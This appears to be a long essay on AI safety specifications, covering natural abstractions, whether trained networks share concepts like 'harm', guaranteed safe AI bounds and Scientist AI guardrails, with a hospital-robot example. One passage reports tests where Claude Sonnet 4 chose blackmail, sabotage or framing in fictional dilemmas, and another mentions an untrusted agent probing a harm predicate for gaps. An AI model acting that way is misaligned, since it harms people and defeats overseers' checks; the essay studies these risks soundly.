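A probe for harm can work only if the trained model represents something close to harm in the first place. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop, gives a reason to expect that it does. The hypothesis combines three claims:

- The world has compact summaries that are useful far from their source. A nurse at the far end of the ward can make use of a cart's position and speed, but not of the vibrations of each atom in it.
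- Many different learners find these summaries if they learn about the same world.
- Most human concepts are among the summaries.

Good summaries might exist even if learners with different sensors and tasks pick up different ones. Machines might also share concepts that people lack.

The natural abstraction hypothesis resembles reference magnetism, since both hold that the world itself makes some categories better than others. But reference magnetism is a theory of what words refer to, and nobody can compute the definitions it depends on. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts what learners will represent, so experiments can provide evidence against it. It doesn't answer Putnam, because we can still apply the swap to whatever a learner represents. But it could help with the robot whose camera recognises patients by their wristbands. "Patient" is a far better summary than "thing with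 a wristband on it", because it also predicts breathing, speech and movement.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. They start from a problem they associate with Quine, that two theories can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. Their answer concerns *latent variables*, which are quantities that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both learners observe. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

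- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: either part is enough to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. We can measure it in any small region, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in a distant one.

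Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. The theorem is that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Naturalness is enough because, when Bob's variable has a fixed value, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Both of these equal Alice's variable, so they always equal each other. Independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so each value of Bob's variable allows only one value of Alice's.

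No weaker condition is enough, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable. Mediation would hold, since being told X₁ again adds no information about X₂ once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well.

If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, but they may still be labelled differently. Alice might store a coin's chance of landing heads while Bob stores its chance of landing tails, so her 0.7 is his 0.3. A few shared examples would reveal the difference.

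### Two thousand coin flips

Coin flips show how this works when the conditions hold only approximately. A coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, is unknown and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. X₁ is the first 1,000 flips and X₂ is the next 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. It satisfies redundancy only roughly, because we can estimate the bias from either batch only to within about 0.03.

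Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the bias, while Bob remembers every flip in the first batch. If his list contains 700 heads, Alice can use it to estimate a bias of about 0.7. She can't reconstruct his list from the bias, but this is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that her concept can be recovered from his.

Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth would make it easier to recover from one batch, but it would weaken mediation. If we know only that the bias is between 0.65 and 0.75, the first batch still helps us predict the second.

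Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin flip has one bit. They consider the median of a batch of flips, which in effect records whether heads or tails came up more often. Two batches nearly always have the same median unless the bias is close to one half. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The approximate version of the theorem doubles this figure to guarantee that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is loose but still useful.

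The median isn't a natural latent. If we know only that heads came up more often, the bias could be 0.55 or 0.95, so the first batch would still help us predict the second.

### What the theorem assumes

Wentworth and Lorell note that a given pair of observations may not have a natural latent. They also give an informal argument that learners with limited capacity might use natural latents where they exist, because a natural latent is the least information that accounts for the connection between the observations. The theorem concerns what learners could translate, so it doesn't show that any neural network has learned a natural latent.

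It also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. Suppose two particles always stay close together, either near +10 or near −10. We can work out which side they are on from the position of either one, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe two particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. In that description, we can work out the side only from the midpoint, so the information is no longer redundant. A defender can reply that physical influences travel from place to place, which makes "here" and "there" a better division than "midpoint" and "distance". That seems right for carts and patients, but it is less clear what the corresponding parts would be for a promise or an insult.

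One variable can also determine another without anybody being able to work out the second from the first. If Bob stores the bias in encrypted form, his stored value may determine Alice's completely, but she can't read it without the key. Information theory doesn't account for how much computation a task takes, but a hospital that wants to monitor its robot has to. So even a proof that a network's internal state determines whether Ana is in danger wouldn't give the hospital a usable alarm.

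Which information is useful at a distance depends on the distance. The speed of a cart matters across a ward but makes no difference in another galaxy, so a theory has to say which distances count. The approximate theorem helps by allowing finite errors, but whoever applies it must still choose the parts, and therefore the distances.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models grow, the two kinds measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways.

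The main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten most similar pictures, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the share of these ten neighbours that the two models have in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that size alone can make larger networks appear more alike. Some measures give higher scores to networks with more activations per layer, even on random data. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which raises the chance of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled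 data produced.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the inputs at once. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall layout.

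Even the agreement about neighbours is rather coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from, and the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Given a picture of a car, the vision model might now find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew.

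Part of the drop comes from the measure, because the ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this effect in *From Plato to Aristotle*. But the measure can't explain the whole drop, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Richer captions didn't close the gap, and making descriptions longer stopped helping at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that those that were newer and stronger on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched vision models more closely.

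Whether the overall layout converges is still unsettled. Shi and colleagues attribute the disappearance of the CKA trend partly to how Gröger and colleagues corrected for the choice of layers. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports global convergence with another measure. It links all the inputs into a tree using the shortest possible connections and checks whether two models produce the same links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the evidence about neighbours.

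*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 between language models with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained models. Networks of similar design can therefore represent inputs similarly before they have learned anything about the world. Trained networks may still share some of what they have learned, but a high score alone is poor evidence that they do.

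### Translating between models

A more direct test is to convert one model's internal states into another's. Koepke and colleagues mention several successes by other researchers, including a linear map from image models to language models and a method that translates between text representations without matched examples, but object that these results come from restricted settings. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) is closer to the robot's case because it addresses whether networks that predict how actions change a situation come to share an internal structure. It describes *model stitching*, which joins part of one network to part of another, as a rigorous test of whether their internal states are interchangeable.

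A translation between two networks is evidence of shared concepts only if the attempt to find one could have failed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that a claim of convergence is neither true nor false until we say which transformations count as preserving a representation. If we allow every linear map, a small sample can make almost any two networks equivalent. For example, if 1,000 sentences produce 1,000 linearly independent lists of 4,096 activations, some linear map sends those lists to any 1,000 targets we choose. Newman made much the same objection to Russell, that finding a relation with the right structure shows little if we may pick any relation we like. Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on others.

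Training a network again can also change what it represents. Shi and colleagues analyse two simple kinds of learner mathematically. In the first, the training procedure determines whether separate runs agree on the distances between inputs. In the second, two versions with different training objectives come to agree on which pairs of inputs are closer together than others, but not on the distances themselves. Experiments with these learners confirmed the main predictions, but several predictions failed for ordinary trained networks, which don't meet the theorems' assumptions.

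Agreement between networks doesn't establish that they are right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar representations don't settle what the networks represent, and connects this with philosophy's disjunction problem. For example, the state of the robot's camera for "patient" could equally mean "patient or cart with a wristband". Two robots trained on the same ward could agree perfectly because both rely on wristbands.

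### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky has described an AI's thoughts as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that most of their disagreement comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects. If human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's, the AI can't follow instructions faithfully, because it can't represent what they mean. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted that version and used fewer resources. Wentworth says he would find a 99 per cent probability of doom reasonable in such a world. He gives Yudkowsky roughly a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right about this.

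Yudkowsky's reply narrows the disagreement. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since electrons are part of the world any good predictor has to deal with. He expects more divergence in concepts about action, and the most in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand". Nothing in the environment is easy in itself, and an AI that never experiences effort may have no such category. He thinks human values and *corrigibility* (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) are both heavily reflective.

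Another participant answered that anyone who predicts human behaviour has to model human values, even if those values depend on how human minds work. Knowing the correct answer to a maths problem helps to predict students' mistakes, and knowing what people are trying to achieve similarly helps to predict their behaviour. This seems a good reply for systems trained on human writing, which is full of people explaining, disputing and acting on their values. But the same participant also said that a system can represent our values without adopting them.

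Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably direct an AI at a goal its builders intend, even if the AI has a suitable concept, and he suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this. Wentworth, the more optimistic of the two, answered that they hardly differ on this point, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either.

### From "tree" to "harm"

Even if networks converge on "tree", the case that they converge on "harm" is weaker, and the two conditions on natural latents help explain why. Bark, leaves and branches each indicate a tree, so the concept is highly redundant. A broken arm is similar, since the scan, the swelling and Ana's account of what happened all reveal it. But humiliation is a harm that doesn't appear on a scan. Whether a cut is harm depends on its purpose and on Ana's consent, which nobody can infer from the wound, since a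 surgeon's cut can look just like an attacker's.

"Injury" is therefore a better candidate for a natural latent than "harm". This is a problem if we want the robot to avoid harm, because a learner might settle on "injury" instead and still classify most labelled examples correctly.

A language model learns from more than wounds, because it has to predict when people will call something harmful. That should give it a concept of harm much closer to ours. But people disagree about what counts as harm. A model may represent a lawyer's concept, a nurse's or the one used in the hospital's incident form, and somebody still has to choose among them. Models in the experiments on truth probes similarly represented what Alice believed.

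The results about neighbours also suggest caution. Koepke and colleagues found good agreement on broad categories but much less on fine distinctions within them. Fine distinctions rarely matter for trees, such as whether a large shrub counts as one. But the effect of a safety rule depends on whether harm includes a shove as well as a crash, and a planner that searches for the quickest allowed plan will often end up near that boundary. I think models probably share our idea of clear cases of harm, but agreement about trees is little evidence that they would draw the line where we would.

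### Conduct that carries over to new situations

Developers can also look at what a trained model does in situations unlike its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. The model chose one of these options 22 per cent of the time. After they trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing such options in similar dilemmas, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also contained careful ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3 per cent.

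Kutasov and colleagues also wrote training conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, which had brought the rate down to about 1 per cent. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without Claude's final rewrite of each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 per cent.

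Advice about somebody else's dilemma probably wouldn't have this effect on a model with no general idea of wrongdoing, so I think the result is some evidence that the model has a usable concept in this area. But we can't tell from it how close that concept is to ours. The model might instead have learned to play a character called Claude who behaves well. Some of the findings fit that explanation. Before the new training, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had another name, and even a later model, Opus 4.5, gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain how several of their methods work, and their tests didn't examine the model's internal concepts.

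Training examples can also leave open which values a model will adopt. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models generalised from the same examples to different values.

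## Is indeterminate interpretation the main obstacle for safety specifications based on world models?

A proof that a robot avoids harm depends on how its engineers defined harm. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name *guaranteed safe AI* to designs that aim to prove a mathematical limit on an AI system's chance of doing something unacceptable. They argue that tests alone can't provide a strong enough limit, because testers can miss failures and conditions change once people start using a system.

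### World model, specification and verifier

In the formal definition, a *policy* chooses each action based on what the system has observed and done so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set allows for uncertainty that nobody can express as a number, so the model could allow Ana to walk in any direction without giving each direction a probability. The specification turns a policy and a world model into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the robot hurts a patient, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. The policy can be a neural network that nobody understands, since the guarantee comes from the other parts.

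One form of specification that Dalrymple and colleagues consider is a logical formula whose predicates are neural networks trained to recognise human concepts in physical states. The ward's rule would still be "for all x, if Patient(x) then not Hit(x)", but a network would determine which physical states count as hits.

Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a definition of harm, which they call a starting point. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and the situation has a default value. An action harms someone if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose the robot brings Ana's tablets two hours late, which has a value of 0.7, when it could have brought them on time, which has a value of 0.9. The delay counts as harm if the default is 0.8 but not if it is 0.6. The formula is exact, but somebody still has to choose the default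 and value every outcome.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

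The programme has since scaled back its ambitions for gatekeepers and expanded those for tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped selecting a team for specialised machine-learning research because general-purpose models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the £18 million for that research went to tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

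Its first applications are in cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has a budget of £59 million and is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a verified firewall, which he chose for urgency and faster feedback. Engineers can also state what a firewall should block much more precisely than what counts as harm on a hospital ward. The broader aim of guaranteeing the safety of general-purpose AI remains a research plan.

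Ammann also observes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A simple inequality shows why.

### A bound with three terms

Let R be the event that the robot really harms a patient during a shift, and let H be the formal harm predicate. P gives probabilities in the real world when the verified robot is operating, and Q gives the world model's probabilities. Real harm either comes with formal harm or it doesn't, so

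*P(R) = P(R and H) + P(R and not H) ≤ P(H) + P(R and not H)*

The verifier proves something about Q(H), not P(H). Let D be the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. H is one such event, so P(H) ≤ Q(H) + D. Therefore

*P(R) ≤ Q(H) + D + P(R and not H)*

We can call these terms the proved risk, the model error and the coverage gap. Suppose they are 0.000001, 0.001 and 0.01. The total is then 0.011001, and the proved risk is less than a hundredth of one per cent of it. A proof a hundred times weaker would raise the total by less than 1 per cent, while halving the coverage gap would nearly halve the total. The engineers still need a proof, because without one Q(H) could be anything up to 1, but improving an already good proof hardly lowers the total.

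| Term | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved risk | 0.000001 | a safer policy or a tighter proof |
| Model error | 0.001 | a more accurate world model, or one that allows for more possibilities |
| Coverage gap | 0.01 | a broader or more accurate harm predicate |

Engineers can trade one term for another. If the world model contains a set of distributions, the proof must hold for the worst of them, and the model error becomes the distance from the real world to the nearest distribution in the set. Letting Ana walk in any direction reduces the model error but makes it harder to prove that the risk is small. Similarly, a broader predicate, such as "the robot touches anything warm", reduces the coverage gap but limits what the robot can do.

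A verifier can't establish the other two terms, but a hospital can estimate them. If staff see no harm that the predicate missed in N independent shifts, a standard 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of such a harm per shift is about 3/N. A limit of 0.01 takes 300 shifts. Matching the proved risk of 0.000001 would take three million, or more than 8,000 years for one robot working one shift a day. The estimate also assumes that conditions don't change and that staff notice every harm, including harms that leave no bruise.

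### Connecting the model to the ward

H is a set of states of the world model, so P(H) in the inequality has no meaning until something connects those states to the real ward. Let f be the function that maps each real course of events to the model's description of it. Then "H happens in the world" means that f(what happened) is in H. The model error and the coverage gap both depend on f, but the proved risk doesn't, because the verifier never uses f.

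If we apply Putnam's swap by exchanging patients with carts in f, in the world model and in H all at once, each of the three terms stays the same. The robot's conduct was likewise unchanged under a complete permutation.

Suppose instead that the camera software labels the carts "patient" and the patients "cart", while the bumper and the motors work normally. The robot keeps well away from anything labelled "patient", but not from anything else. The model predicts that the robot will hit a "patient" in one shift in a million and a "cart" in one shift in twenty. The robot actually hits Ana or Ben in one shift in twenty. If the model tracks only features that patients and carts share, every prediction matches the robot's own records. The proved risk is 0.000001 and the model error can be zero, but the coverage gap is 0.05.

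More predictions of the same kind would never reveal this fault. A nurse would find it at once by comparing the labels with the people in the beds. A richer model would probably reveal it too, because it would include behavior that distinguishes patients from carts, such as breathing and talking.

### The Scientist AI predictor

Bengio and colleagues propose a different way to obtain a world model and a harm predicate. Their predictor, part of a design called Scientist AI, assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. It is trained to match the *posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating a broad initial distribution over causal models on a fixed dataset. Training may not reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A separate program uses the predictor as a guardrail, withholding any answer or action that would raise the estimated log-odds of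 a harmful event H by too much.

Before training, the data go through a process that separates facts from claims. A measurement is recorded as a fact, but a sentence from a website is recorded as "this source said that x". To explain why the source said it, the predictor must also account for whether x is true. The paper lists what this process must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm.

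The main theorem concerns dangerous predictors, meaning those whose guarded use would raise the log-odds of H, as measured by the posterior, beyond a chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their training loss. If at most a share s of any group is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most c, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most c × s. If s is one in a billion and c is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, but say neither can be computed directly in practice.

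The guarantee is relative to the posterior, so any difference between the posterior and the real world is still model error. The designers must also choose the harmful event H. Bengio and colleagues say that finding one that stands up to optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think H needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and not what the predictor learns. That protects the predictor, but their design also allows the surrounding program to consult an untrusted agent, which could search for gaps in H by proposing plans until one passes.

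Bengio and colleagues make their assumptions about meaning unusually explicit. A predictor has *semantic coverage* if it doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically require it to. They assume that enough data and computation will produce semantic coverage, mainly because a statement has to fit its paraphrases and translations, what it implies and contradicts, and any relevant measurements. A strange hidden meaning would need a longer description and would rarely fit all of these.

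This is a plausible reason to expect that "patient" won't mean "patient before 2030, cart afterwards". It is a weaker reason to rule out rival interpretations that are also simple. Suppose "x is true" came to mean "well-informed people would say x". Nearly all the data would fit this interpretation, as with the human simulator in the vault example. Measurements that contradict expert opinion count against this interpretation, but only on topics where someone has made them. Bengio and colleagues present semantic coverage as an assumption and suggest ways to test it.

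If the assumption holds, ambiguity makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose the robot is about to read out Ana's diagnosis in front of her visitors. The predictor gives a weight of 99 per cent to reading "harm" as injury, which has a probability of 0.001 whatever the robot does. It gives 1 per cent to a reading that also includes humiliation, under which the probability of harm is 0.9 if the robot speaks and 0.001 if it stays silent. The weighted average is about 0.01 if the robot speaks, ten times as high as if it stays silent, so a strict enough guardrail would stop it. But the same guardrail would also stop the robot from delivering the morning tablets if the predictor gave 1 per cent to a reading that counts waking a patient as harm.

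A shared misreading would also undermine a calculation in the paper. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that could damage 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each. If each mistake had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A predictor that interpreted "harm" as physical injury could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one error. They accept that such a misreading would be dangerous, and rely on semantic coverage and the rarity of dangerous predictors to make it unlikely.

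### Is indeterminacy fundamental?

These bounds are the same under a complete permutation, so Ana is exactly as safe. That holds even if, as somebody persuaded by Putnam might say, the bounds aren't about harm because nothing makes the symbol H, or even the English word "harm", refer to it.

A better argument starts from the coverage gap. To prove a limit on P(R and not H), engineers would need a formal predicate for R, which would be another H with its own coverage gap. Putnam's "just more theory" reply has a practical counterpart here, since further formalization never removes the last informal step. But the hospital can estimate the gap without a proof, by asking whether anyone got hurt. If the staff disagree about what counts as harm, it can let R include everything that any of them would call harm.

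Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, goes further and argues that harm cannot be completely specified. He measures, in bits, how uncertain we are whether a situation is harmful and how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. His theorem is that the specification never removes all of it. In his proof sketch, he reasons that harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. If the specification removed all the uncertainty, it would determine what is harmful, and Young says this contradicts the premise that harm contains information the specification lacks.

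The first step of Young's argument assumes its conclusion. A photocopy is external to the original page but can contain every word on it. If a doctor rules on four kinds of contact, a list of the four rulings captures them completely. Young is right that people disagree about harm and that no list covers every future situation, but his theorem doesn't prove that every specification must fall short.

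He also proposes the share of uncertainty removed as a measure of safety, with a lower share meaning a more dangerous system. Suppose the four kinds of contact are equally common:

| Contact | Harmful? | Cautious rule | Lax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| brush | no | allows | allows |
| nudge | no | forbids | allows |
| shove | yes | forbids | allows |
| crash | yes | forbids | forbids |

Without a rule, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether a contact is harmful. Under the cautious rule, the one allowed contact is harmless and two of the three forbidden ones are harmful, which leaves 0.69 bits on average. Under the lax rule, one of the three allowed contacts is harmful and so is the forbidden one, which also leaves 0.69 bits. Both rules therefore remove 31 per cent of the uncertainty, but a robot that obeys the cautious rule never harms anyone in this example, while one that obeys the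 lax rule may shove Ana. A safety specification can forbid some harmless actions, as long as it forbids every harmful one and leaves the robot enough to do.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes the more careful claim that no formal statement of values, whether a reward function or a list of principles, can by itself keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. Spizzirri's premises are that facts about what people choose don't imply what ought to happen, that human values conflict and have no common scale, and that any fixed statement of values will misfit the situations that AI itself creates. He adds that the usual remedies undermine each other. For example, learning values from data requires consistent data, but resolving the inconsistencies requires a value judgement that can't come from the data.

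The premise about facts and values is an objection to inferring values from behaviour alone, but a hospital can supply the value judgement itself by deciding that its robot must not injure anyone. The premise about conflicting values is an objection to ranking every possible outcome on one scale, whereas a safety specification only has to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. Spizzirri replies that a system that acts must still choose, and that it can't claim to be aligned if it breaks ties arbitrarily. This doesn't follow if both options are acceptable, as when the robot tosses a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben gets tablets first and nobody is wronged either way.

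The problems may be soluble even though each requires the others to be solved. In the equations x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, for example, we need y to find x and x to find y, but we can solve for both together.

Spizzirri's premise about new situations is his strongest. In his example, "transparency" at first means giving clear explanations. Once a system can give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, the word could mean clarity or accuracy, and the old examples don't settle which. He thinks retraining never catches up with such changes, but it might if they are slow enough or if the system has to stop when conditions change. His argument is a good reason not to rely on a specification forever without revising it. Since he claims only that specifications are insufficient by themselves, he doesn't rule out designs that add monitoring and regular revision.

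### Accuracy, coverage and cost

A more practical view is that questions about reference make no difference, and that guaranteed safe AI is limited by the accuracy of world models, the coverage of specifications and the computation required. Calculating how model errors accumulate supports much of this view. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. To keep the total error to 0.001 over an eight-hour shift, ε would have to be about 3.5 in a billion.

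Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for safety proofs. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, that every safety method relies on some assumptions about the world, and that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. The last argument doesn't seem to follow, because a dangerous plan needs accurate predictions only about the events it depends on, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Even proofs about software can leave something out. They also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

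They suggest limiting how long a system may run before someone verifies it again, and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations during operation stop fitting the world model. These measures help with model error, but they can miss the coverage gap. If the robot humiliates Ana exactly as the model predicted, the observations still fit the model, so the backup controller doesn't take over.

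The computation needed for proofs is becoming less of a limit, at least for software, as Claude's proofs for 123 libraries suggest. Reducing it mainly shrinks the term that was already smallest. The coverage gap can also grow, because it depends on how the robot behaves. An estimate of 0.01 from a robot that chooses ordinary plans is a poor guide to the gap for a robot that searches thousands of plans for the fastest, as the delivery round's planner does.

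For a robot on a ward, the coverage gap is therefore probably the main obstacle, followed by model error over long periods. For a firewall, the order may be reversed. The practical view is right that permutations don't matter, but it would be wrong to treat meaning as irrelevant, because the coverage gap comes partly from words like "harm" whose application nobody has settled, as well as from conditions that nobody wrote down.

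### Replacing the world model

The meaning of a specification becomes a bigger problem when engineers replace the world model. In 2011 Peter de Blanc used the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent adopts a new world model that may not contain the things its goal refers to in the old one. A safety specification has the same problem, because engineers write H in terms of the old model's states.

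Suppose the old model represents the ward as four labelled discs on a floor plan, for Ana, Ben and the two carts. The new model learns from video and tracks four unlabelled shapes. To carry the specification over, the engineers have to match discs with shapes, and they might look for a match under which both models make the same predictions. If the old model treats every disc alike, as something that stays put until somebody moves it, the models' general predictions agree under all 24 possible matches. Only four of these match the patients' discs with the patients' shapes. Under the other 20, the specification allows the robot to run into Ana, Ben or both. These mismatches have consequences because, unlike a complete permutation, they leave the motors unchanged. One labelled picture of the ward would rule out all 20.

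Other cases need a decision as well as a label. The new model might represent the tube that connects Ana to her drip, which the old model left out. A nurse or a doctor then has to decide whether the robot has hit Ana if it catches the tube and pulls out the needle. The old model can't settle this, because a translation of "Hit" that counts the tube as part of Ana and one that doesn't agree on every situation the old model could describe.

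The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe partly avoids this problem. The harmful event is expressed as an English sentence, and all the causal models the predictor considers share the same set of sentences, so the sentence stays available when one causal model replaces another. But the predictor has to learn what "the robot hit Ana" implies about tubes.

An old proof therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a new world model, even if the new one predicts better. The engineers have to repeat the proof and check the translation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. The same method would work for two candidate translations, but it would need to find cases like the drip tube before the robot encounters them.
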